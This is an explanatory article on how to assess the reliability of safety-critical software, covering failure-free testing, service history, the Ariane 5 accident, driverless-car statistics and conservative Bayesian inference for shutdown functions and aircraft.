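Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why testing adds so little support to claims of extreme reliability. Suppose an assessor thinks a flight control program is equally likely to have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The program then runs for 10,000 hours, more than a year, without failing. The chance of this was 99.999% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one. Because the result was almost certain either way, it raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 50.02%.

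A simple model shows how much prior confidence the assessor needs. Treat the assessor's prior confidence as if it were b hours of failure-free operation. After a failure-free test of t hours, the probability that the program runs for another s hours without failing is

(b + t) ÷ (b + t + s).

If the assessor has no prior confidence, b is zero, and a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t without failure. For a 10,000-hour test to give an even chance of another million failure-free hours, the assessor must start with confidence equivalent to 990,000 failure-free hours, so nearly all the confidence after the test comes from what the assessor believed before it.

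Ladkin doubts that anyone can justify such prior confidence, since even very good developers deliver programs with some faults. Those faults may be harmless, but an assessor would need a reason to believe this about a new program.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if developers built software this reliable, nobody would know until it had been used a great deal. Littlewood later estimated that the critical computers on aircraft such as the A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. A new aircraft should be at least as safe, but Littlewood thinks manufacturers probably cannot demonstrate this before certification.

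### The dispute over independent trials

The zero-failure formula is valid only if the tests form a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each have the same chance of failure regardless of earlier results, like tosses of the same coin. Daniels and Tudor argue that most software does not behave like this, and that the formula therefore gives people too much confidence in tests and operating records.

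One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a counter every time it runs. The counter can hold numbers only up to 65,535, so on run 65,536 it returns to zero and the program produces a wrong output. A tester could watch 65,535 successful runs and become very confident in the program, even though the next run is certain to fail.

The other main example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020.

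Littlewood and Strigini replied in the same journal, and Ladkin (2022) replied there separately in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. All three accept that the model does not suit every program. But they argue that it can work even for a deterministic program if the testers meet its conditions, because the randomness comes from the environment. In their view, the two examples break those conditions.

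#### The counter

Ladkin points out that a trial must have a defined starting state, an input and an outcome. Daniels and Tudor never define the starting state, and in their example each run changes the starting state of the next. Programmers commonly prevent this by resetting the memory before each calculation.

If the shutdown function resets its memory before every demand, the count never builds up. The testers must make sure the function also does this at the plant, because resetting the memory only in the tests would hide the fault.

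If the function does not reset its memory, the testers can start each test with a counter value chosen at random from those that occur in use. Over a long period every value is equally likely, so the fault causes a failure in one test in 65,536. The testers would have a 93% chance of missing it in 4,603 tests, but a fault this rare would not make a claimed pfd of 0.001 false.

Daniels and Tudor are right that 65,535 consecutive successful runs provide no evidence about the next run of this program. Their example therefore rules out one way of testing, but not the statistical approach in general. It also shows that an average failure rate can hide the danger of two identical computers, started at the same moment, overflowing their counters together, which makes the second computer useless as a backup.

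#### The leap day

Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day example a textbook mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, testers need a representative sample of the dates on which people will use it. For the shutdown function, they could give each simulated emergency a random date. One day in 1,461 is a leap day, so 4,603 tests have about a 96% chance of including at least one. A single test set on 29 February would be quicker and would find the fault for certain.

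Ladkin adds that a record of past dates alone supports no useful conclusion about future dates. The usual solution is to separate the part of the program that depends on the date and analyse its code, then use statistics for the rest, though this may not always be possible.

Daniels and Tudor write that the 35,040 hours would give "a high degree of confidence that the software is correct". Even if the formula's conditions held, it would support only the claim, at 99% confidence, that the software fails at most once in about 7,600 hours on average. An incorrect program that fails every leap day would meet that bound, because it fails only about once in 35,000 hours.

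The example is more convincing as a warning about hidden inputs. Testers can sample dates only if they know the program uses them, and Daniels and Tudor stress how hard it is to identify everything in the environment that affects a program. Ladkin agrees that this is a practical problem and describes a North Sea trial in which experimenters jammed the GPS signal and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar and other equipment stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said it did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS timing.

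#### Long runs and short runs

Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is different from running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin replies that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies form nearly the same Bernoulli process. That is true if every trial begins from the same state. But a program that gradually uses up its memory and crashes after 100 hours would pass all million one-hour runs and fail the long one. For software that runs continuously without a reset, Daniels and Tudor have the better argument.

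#### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock that stores nothing between demands. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the reactor protection system, whose shutdown function is much like such an interlock. Demands on it may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the Sizewell B target of 10⁻³ with high confidence. Both sides also agree that testing cannot demonstrate the targets for aircraft in advance.

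They still disagree about software that stores a lot of information and has a fairly modest target. Littlewood and Strigini point to statistical models that do not assume a constant chance of failure, and some methods do not assume independence either. Such models do not make testing easier, though. Butler and Finelli noted that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers need even more tests, because they have to estimate it at each point.

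Littlewood and Strigini also criticise the alternative, arguing that Daniels and Tudor's appeal to the airliner record is itself an informal statistical argument. If Daniels and Tudor could show that most systems achieved the target because of the standard, they could estimate how likely it is that the next aircraft will achieve the target.

### Meeting the conditions

Testers must first define a trial. For the shutdown function, a trial could start with the program in its reset state and the pressure at a normal level. The pressure then rises to the threshold, and the function passes if the heating stops in time.

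Some functions need to remember earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood describe one that stores a series of temperatures to detect a rapid rise. Testers can treat the whole series since the last reset as one input, which makes the trials independent again. They must prove that the program always returns to its starting state, or identify every case where it does not and exclude those cases from the count.

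The emergencies must also be a random sample. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which each case is as likely to come up as it would be in actual use. Tests at the limits of a sensor's range are a good way to find faults, but they do not count towards the 4,603 if the testers chose them for that reason. Repeating tests does not help either, because a deterministic program that starts from the same state gives the same answer every time. Running 100 emergencies 46 times therefore provides only 100 independent results. At 99% confidence, these support a pfd of about 0.045, far above the target of 0.001.

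Ladkin and Littlewood require the testers to detect every failure, including those that another failure hides. If the test equipment detects only half of the failures, 4,603 apparently successful tests support a pfd of 0.002 instead of 0.001, and the testers need about 9,200 such tests to support 0.001.

The program, its hardware and the mix of inputs must be the same in testing as in use. Under IEC's annex, developers who rely on past operation need only a "similar" operational profile, but Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical one. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. That combination may never appear in the supplier's records, yet occur occasionally at a new customer's site. The software then stops doing its job, even though the old and new profiles are otherwise identical.

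No tester can know a future profile exactly, and a small omission matters more when the target is stricter. If the tests leave out a kind of emergency that makes up 0.1% of real demands, the pfd they support can double from 0.001 to 0.002. With a target of 10⁻⁶, the same omission could leave the real pfd a thousand times above the target.

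## Service history as evidence

Software already in use may have run for far longer than anyone could test it. Developers can offer this record of past operation, called service history, as evidence of how the software will behave in a new system. The statistics are the same as for failure-free testing. But testers can arrange the right conditions in advance, while anyone relying on service history has to establish from old records that the conditions were right. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) remark in their guide for the FAA, *Software Service History Handbook*, that the idea seems simple in theory but has proved extremely problematic in practice.

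### What the record must establish

Suppose a supplier has sold the shutdown function to 100 other plants. Each has had ten emergencies a year for five years, and nobody has reported a failure. These 5,000 demands would support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. An assessor needs to know four things about this record before relying on it at a new plant.

The service history must concern the version being assessed. If the supplier released the current version a year ago, only the last 1,000 demands involved it, and these support a pfd claim no lower than 0.0046. The earlier demands may still be useful evidence, but the assessor needs a separate argument that confidence in the old version carries over to the new one.

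The operational profile must also be the same. If power cuts caused a tenth of the emergencies at the other plants but will cause all of them at the new one, the relevant record is 500 demands, which support a pfd of about 0.009.

Assessors must know how much the device has been used, and sales figures do not show this. If 40 of the 100 plants keep the device in a storeroom as a spare, the true number of demands is 3,000. Some faults appear only in long runs, so guidance for air traffic software has a rule for adding up the hours of several copies to ensure that at least one has run long enough.

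Finally, service history is sound evidence only if people noticed failures and reported them. When a shutdown function fails, a relief valve may protect the vessel, and the operators may blame a faulty sensor. They may also restart the system without telling the supplier. In such cases, a record without reported failures partly reflects poor reporting.

Even a good reporting system can lose important details. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study by the electronics company Thales for the FAA, explains that airlines typically send problem data to suppliers in monthly batches. These batches may be enough to count failures, but an engineer who wants to know what the software was doing when a failure occurred needs more detail.

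### Ariane 5

The National Research Council committee cites the Ariane 5 rocket to show that software can be dependable in one system and not in another. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the accident to software from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

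The engineers had reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. Part of its software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this code kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature. The board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

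The code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected to reduce the load on the processor, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

This was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and one of the unprotected values became too large to convert. The unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

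Ariane 4 had been flying since 1988, and its record correctly showed that the value stayed within range on Ariane 4's flight path. More launches on that path would not have shown whether the value would stay within range at Ariane 5's higher velocities.

The earlier success also made people less likely to look for the problem. The specification for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit on it. Engineers simulated the whole flight with a model in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The board concluded that a realistic test could have exposed the fault.

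Mutuel and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new systems in detail, including the range of values the software exchanges with its surroundings and how often it exchanges them. Such a comparison would probably have drawn attention to Ariane 5's horizontal velocity. It also takes much less effort than accumulating more operating hours, which would not have helped in that case.

### Proven in use and product service history

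IEC 61508 allows developers to rely on existing software that is "proven in use". They must show from operating experience with a specific configuration that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. The software must have a clearly restricted and specified function. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough, and the developers must analyse and test the effect of any difference. On Ariane 5, the developers would have had to examine the new trajectory before relying on the software's earlier service record.

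DO-178C uses the term "product service history". Its predecessor DO-178B, as Ferrell and Ferrell quote it, defined this as an unbroken period of operation in a known environment, during which successive failures are recorded. A company can use such a history in place of some of the standard's usual evidence, for example when a program's developers never kept the required design records. The company must say in its certification plan which objectives the history will satisfy, what counts as an error, what error rate is acceptable and what kind of problem would invalidate the history.

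Under IEC 61508, a good service record supports a claim that dangerous faults are rare enough for a SIL, while under DO-178C it makes up for missing evidence about development.

DO-178C also does not say how much service is enough, so each company has to agree on an amount with the authorities. Ferrell and Ferrell report that a group working on air traffic software tried to set minimum service periods, with longer periods for more critical software. The group could not agree because the proposals came from research on software reliability, a field that some people did not consider mature.

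In practice, this route rarely succeeds. Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into a series of questions for deciding whether a service history is usable, and most combinations of answers led to rejecting the history. They saw limited scope for using service history at Level D. They also proposed treating the whole system as a black box and setting a minimum period of service for each level, but this needed further research.

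Other industries are cautious too. According to the same study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept software service history at the highest level of criticality. Under British railway guidance, service history alone is unlikely to justify changes to a high-integrity system, because the required failure rates are so low.

Aviation guidance treats failures in a service history as evidence about the development process. For example, errors that return after being fixed suggest poor version control, and failures on unusual inputs suggest weak requirements or testing. The history may still be valid if the developers can show that the mistake was an isolated lapse. Daniels and Tudor give another reason to look beyond the number of failures, which is that defects can cluster in some components. In an analysis they cite of a numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known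 defects. A failure in one component is therefore a reason to suspect more faults there.

### Commercial and open-source software

Companies increasingly want to build aircraft systems with commercial or open-source software, which may have millions of users but few of the development records that DO-178C requires. Daniels and Tudor describe strong industry lobbying to accept such software based on its service history.

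RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a supplement to DO-178C on the subject. The first edition covers Levels C and D, and a revision will add Levels A and B, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024). The committee also discussed how to judge from service history whether software is equally safe. It planned a separate report on where members agreed, where they disagreed, and what information they would need to reach agreement.

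The draft supplement opened for public comment in February 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-337*, 2025). In December 2025, a member of RTCA's management committee asked what regulators thought about using commercial software at Levels A and B. An FAA representative replied that the agency wanted to see the finished document and how industry used it before deciding (RTCA, *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary*, 2026).

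In a June status report, the FAA (2026) still listed the supplement, DO-395, as work in progress. The agency planned to cover it in a new edition of its guidance on airborne software. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* page gives June 2027 as the target for both the revision on Levels A and B and the report on service history. Until then, companies that want credit for past operation have to negotiate it case by case.

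### Driverless cars

Driverless cars accumulate service history much faster than most safety-critical systems. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving would show that such cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, supporting a rate no higher than this at 95% confidence takes

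3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating the true death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost the distance in the first calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

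The record does include deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider.

Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. But the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison cannot exclude such crashes for Waymo alone. At RAND's human rate, one would expect

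270 million × 1.09 ÷ 100 million ≈ 2.9 deaths.

Even if the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe were the only ones, cars no safer than human drivers would have a 44% chance of a record at least this good. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to support RAND's claim at 95% confidence. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Waymo, because the national rate spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles involved. National figures also include rural roads and many freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Still, there have been too few deaths to show whether Waymo's cars are less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash.

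The result for injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 208 in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction from that number is very unlikely to be luck, but differences in how Waymo and the police record crashes, or an imperfect choice of comparable drivers, could still explain part of it. A large reduction in injuries also does not guarantee an equal reduction in deaths, since the worst crashes often have different causes, such as very high speed.

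The total also combines many versions of the software. Suppose, for illustration, that ten versions had each driven 27 million of Waymo's 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, the latest version's record would support only an upper limit of about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The combined record is better evidence about Waymo's process for developing and releasing software, which has kept injuries low through repeated changes, than about the version now on the road.

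Waymo's routes have changed too. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small part of the 270 million miles. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

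According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. The incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes, even though a car that drives into a closed road could kill a worker. To learn from such events, an assessor needs a record of dangerous behaviour as well as of crashes. A week later, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where its cars had built up most of their service history.

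## Combining confidence in the process with failure-free operation

When neither tests nor past operation can show that software meets its target, assessors need prior confidence, which usually comes from how the developers built and checked the software. To combine this confidence with a record of failure-free operation, assessors must first decide which claim about the software they are confident in, then express their confidence as the probability that the claim is true.

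### Possible perfection

A good development process is meant to prevent and remove faults, and developers may sometimes succeed completely, but such a process does not correspond to any known failure rate. In *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) contrasted estimates of a failure rate with evidence of perfection.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Correct software may still not be perfect. For example, the A320's software at Warsaw met its specification, but the specification was wrong.

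Although any given program either is perfect or is not, its perfection can be given a probability. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs the same methods might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is the share of those that would be perfect.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out two advantages of claiming a probability of perfection. First, the claim holds for any length of service. To be 90% sure that a system will handle 10,000 demands without failure, an assessor needs a probability of failure on demand of about 10⁻⁵. A 90% probability of perfection gives at least the same assurance for 10,000 demands, and also for 10 million. Second, the claim still holds if the operational profile changes, provided that no new kinds of demand appear.

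The possibility that a system is perfect also helps in assessing backup systems. Sizewell B has a complex software-based protection system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hardwired one. Engineers cannot multiply the pfds of two such systems to get the chance that both fail, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. But whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which demand comes next. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if the pfd of the complex system and the probability that the simple one is imperfect are both known, the chance that both systems fail is at most the product of the two. With values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², for example, the limit is 10⁻⁵. In practice assessors are unsure of both numbers, and their doubts about the two may be correlated.

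### Nuclear and aviation practice

Perfect software never fails, so for a single program

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect).

Rushby uses this formula to compare two industries. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and they rely on random testing to show that the second factor is typically below 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development work brings the first factor down to 0.1, testers would only have to show the second is below 10⁻². At 99% confidence, that takes about 460 tests instead of 4,603.

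Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. The first factor, the chance of imperfection, must then meet the 10⁻⁹ target alone, so DO-178B would have to reduce that chance to about one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that it does. The incident record suggests a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, so Rushby finds it plausible that even imperfect software has a failure probability below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so Level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000.

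This estimate is rough and may overstate the standard's effectiveness. If testing the aircraft reduced the second factor to 10⁻⁵, the same incidents would imply that one program in 100 is imperfect. The incidents also involved several different programs. If those were Level A programs and only one in 10,000 is imperfect, tens of thousands of Level A programs would have to be in service.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that aviation may not need such an extreme probability. The 10⁻⁹ target is meant to protect an aircraft type for its whole life. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, its chance of completing that life without a catastrophic failure is at least 99%, however many flights it makes. The required confidence is higher if many programs could each cause a catastrophe. With 100 such programs, each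 with an independent 99% chance of being perfect, the chance that all are perfect is about 37%.

On this view, the answer to Rushby's puzzle about the development levels is that the extra checks at Level A make perfection more probable.

### The worst case for the shutdown function

Certifiers will also want some protection in case the software is imperfect, and failure-free tests can provide it. Combining the tests with a probability of perfection through Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior, which states how probable the assessor considers every possible pfd, and few assessors could justify one. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

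Suppose an assessor gives the shutdown function a probability θ of being perfect and says nothing more. The claim is that its pfd is at most p. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could belong to any pfd above zero. If some of it belonged to values up to p, it would support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above p. A function with a pfd far above p would soon fail a test. The functions most likely to mislead the assessor are those just above p, which pass n tests with a probability of almost (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect function always passes. After n demands without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is therefore

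θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For 99% confidence, the testers need enough demands to make (1 − p)ⁿ no greater than θ ÷ (99 × (1 − θ)). With θ = 0.9 this limit is 1/11, and with p = 0.001 it gives

n ≥ ln(1/11) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,396.7,

so they need 2,397 demands. The table shows how the number changes with the assessor's prior confidence.

| Prior confidence | What the assessor is confident about | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.001 |
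|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Perfection | 2,397 |
| 0.5 | Perfection | 4,593 |
| 0.1 | Perfection | 6,789 |
| 0.01 | Perfection | 9,186 |
| 0.9 | A pfd of at most 0.0001 | 2,663 |
| 0.9 | A pfd of at most 0.001 | No number is enough |

An assessor who starts with a 0.5 probability that the function is perfect needs almost as many tests as the 4,603 given by the zero-failure formula. The tests must make a bad function 99 times less likely to pass than a perfect one, while the formula requires a factor of 100.

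The assessor may prefer to be 90% confident of something weaker than perfection, such as a pfd of at most 0.0001. If the assessor is right, the worst case is a pfd of exactly 0.0001. A function with that pfd has a 23% chance of failing at least once in 2,663 tests, so passing them all is slightly weaker evidence in the function's favour. The assessor needs only 266 extra tests to make up for this.

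If the assessor is 90% confident only that the function meets the target, testing adds nothing. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is a tiny amount higher. The function is equally likely to pass the tests in either case, so the confidence stays at 90% however many it passes. To benefit from testing, the assessor must have some confidence that the function is better than the target.

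This matters because people do argue this way. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) say they have encountered the argument that software developed strictly to SIL 4 has a 90% chance of a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, though they decline to endorse it. Even if the argument were sound, tests could not strengthen a claim of 10⁻⁴ that started from it alone.

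### A number for the plant's risk model

CBI grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the software-based protection system originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or lower. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardwired backup could support a stronger claim. At one stage, people seemed to reason that since they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could claim 10⁻³ with certainty.

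Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. A risk model needs the chance that the next demand fails, which is the average of all the possible pfds, weighted by how probable they are. Suppose an assessor has a doubt x about whether the pfd is at most y. If the doubt is justified, the system might fail on every demand, so the assessor must use

x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is no higher than 10⁻⁴ must therefore use a probability of about 10⁻², a hundred times higher. To use 10⁻³, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in the 10⁻⁴ bound.

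A few failure-free tests greatly reduce the pfd an assessor must assume, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. An assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005 must assume a pfd of 0.0105 before testing, but can assume 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. The worst case is now a 1% chance that the pfd is about 1 in 50. A much higher pfd would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a much lower one would add little to the average.

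This assessor can never use a number below 0.0005 without giving some probability to perfection, however many demands succeed. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the number is 0.00050 if the assessor gives perfection a probability of 0, 0.00019 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.00003 if it is 0.9. In all three cases the assessor started out 99% confident of the same limit. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether a very simple system might be perfect than to say how likely a complex one is to have an extremely small pfd.

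### Predicting future operation

Strigini and Povyakalo used CBI to predict how likely a system is to get through a given number of future demands without failure. If the shutdown function has handled 1,000 demands without failure and its original probability of perfection was 0.5, it has at least an 83% chance of handling the next 1,000 as well. If the original probability was 0.9, the chance is at least 97%. As the number of future demands grows, this guaranteed minimum falls towards the original probability of perfection.

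A prior can look cautious and still lead to optimistic predictions. An assessor might give perfection a probability of 0.5 and, if the function is imperfect, consider every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average pfd of an imperfect function would then be 0.5, which sounds pessimistic. However, functions that bad fail almost at once, so 1,000 successes seem to rule out nearly all of them. The predicted chance of another 1,000 successes is then 99.95%, compared with 83% in the worst case.

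In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended this kind of prediction to assessors who give probabilities for any number of ranges of the pfd, and to records that include failures. In one example, the goal is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed. An assessor who considers every pfd equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad then kept only that prior's probabilities of a pfd up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with these probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, so the other details of the prior had reduced the number needed by more than 42,000.

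A single failure proves that the system is not perfect. If the assessor has not specified how bad an imperfect system might be, the worst case is that it fails on almost every demand, and no later run of successes can make the prediction useful again. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, people normally take it out of service until they have found the fault or shown that it is harmless. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can still make a useful prediction after a failure, but only by stating beforehand how likely various levels of imperfection are.

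Rushby and colleagues think that predictions of this kind explain how aviation certification works. A new aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. Nobody could predict 62 million failure-free flights from 1,000. But a new type enters service with a small fleet, so certifiers initially need confidence only in, say, its first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

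With a probability of perfection of 0.9, every stage that doubles the total number of flights has at least a 97% chance of passing without a failure. But on the day the type enters service, the guaranteed chance that it will complete its whole life without a failure is still little more than 90%, however that life is divided into stages. The stages let the regulator ground the fleet after a first failure, but this is of limited use if that failure is a crash.

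### Driverless cars

Driverless cars do a complex job, and nobody expects their software to be perfect. In 2019 Zhao, Flynn and others adapted CBI to these cars by replacing confidence in perfection with confidence in an ambitious engineering goal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) illustrates the method with a required limit of 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, close to the rate for human drivers, and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰.

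Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developers have reached this goal. The cars must then drive about 75 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they meet the limit, compared with 300 million under the zero-failure formula.

One death raises the requirement from 75 million miles to about 1.7 billion. The increase is this large because of another number the assessor has to supply, the lowest death rate the cars could possibly have, which Salako and Zhao set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In the worst case, cars that reached the goal have this rate. A death would be almost impossible for them, so it is strong evidence that the cars being tested missed the goal. Choosing 10⁻¹² instead would lower the requirement to about 1 billion miles, and no road test could show which value is right.

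### Replacing one version with another

An operator often replaces old software with a version that engineers believe is better, and it is tempting to carry the old version's record over to the new one. Littlewood and colleagues examine what this belief is worth. Suppose the old shutdown function is known to have a pfd of 0.001, and an assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new function has the same pfd if the assessor is right and always fails if the assessor is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand could then be as high as

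0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

At 99% confidence the figure is still about 0.011, eleven times the old pfd. As in Bishop and colleagues' calculation, testing the new version would quickly reduce it.

Assessors usually don't know the old version's pfd exactly. Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse.

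For example, say the old function is equally likely to have a pfd of 0.1 or 0.001. If an assessor uses this as the prior for the new function, 100 successful tests practically rule out 0.1, and the expected pfd drops to 0.0010. But suppose the engineers improved only the bad case, so that the new function has a pfd of 0.01 where the old one would have had 0.1, and 0.001 otherwise. The new function is certainly no worse than the old one, but the tests are less likely to expose the bad case. A function with a pfd of 0.01 passes all 100 tests more than a third of the time, so the expected pfd after the tests is 0.0036.

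### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow the assessor to doubt this. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the chance that a failure follows another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures and successes both come in clusters.

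In the most extreme case, a function that passes the first test passes all the others. A function with a pfd just above 0.001 then has almost a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, so a long run of successes provides hardly any evidence about its pfd. Something similar could happen in practice if every test case is too easy or if the test equipment fails to detect failures.

Salako and Zhao calculated how the confidence of three imaginary assessors would change as failure-free tests accumulated. Each assessor gave a 5% probability to clustering of this kind. Their confidence that the pfd was at most 10⁻⁴ rose at first and then fell towards zero. Confidence fell because, if the tests are independent, even a very good function will fail eventually unless it is perfect, so an extremely long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal failures.

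The possibility of perfection prevents this fall, because a perfect function also passes for ever. But the confidence still has a ceiling. If φ is the probability that the assessor gives to clustering, the ceiling is

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − p)φ).

For the shutdown function with θ = 0.9, a clustering probability φ of 5% limits the confidence to 94.7%, and a φ of 1% limits it to 98.9%. To reach 99%, the assessor must bring φ below about 0.9%. More tests do not help to lower φ. The assessor needs backing evidence, such as an independent check that the test equipment detects failures and that the simulated emergencies are as difficult as real ones.

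### Where the prior confidence comes from

The most serious objection to CBI is that assessors may have no good basis for θ. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that there is little general evidence about how well development methods work. They also note that people become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but an expert on critical software sees few products and rarely finds out how reliable they were.

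One of the two sources of evidence that Strigini and Povyakalo suggest is a company's record with similar products. The zero-failure formula applies to programs as well as to demands. If a company has delivered 29 comparable programs and all were perfect, its record supports the claim that its process produces a perfect program at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. A few companies might have such a record. A company would need about 30,000 perfect programs to support Rushby's figure of one imperfect program in 10,000 with the same confidence.

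The other source is data on faults. Suppose experience suggests that a program of this kind contains 0.5 dangerous faults on average before verification, and that verification finds 90% of them. An average of 0.05 faults then remains, so the chance that the program still contains any is at most 5%. This argument holds only if both figures are reliable and verification works as well on this program as it did on earlier ones.

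Neither source can establish that any earlier program was perfect, because a program that has run for years without trouble may still contain a very rare fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that such programs have a pfd close to zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call such software "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. This more modest claim can require little extra testing, as with the shutdown function, which needs only 266 more tests.

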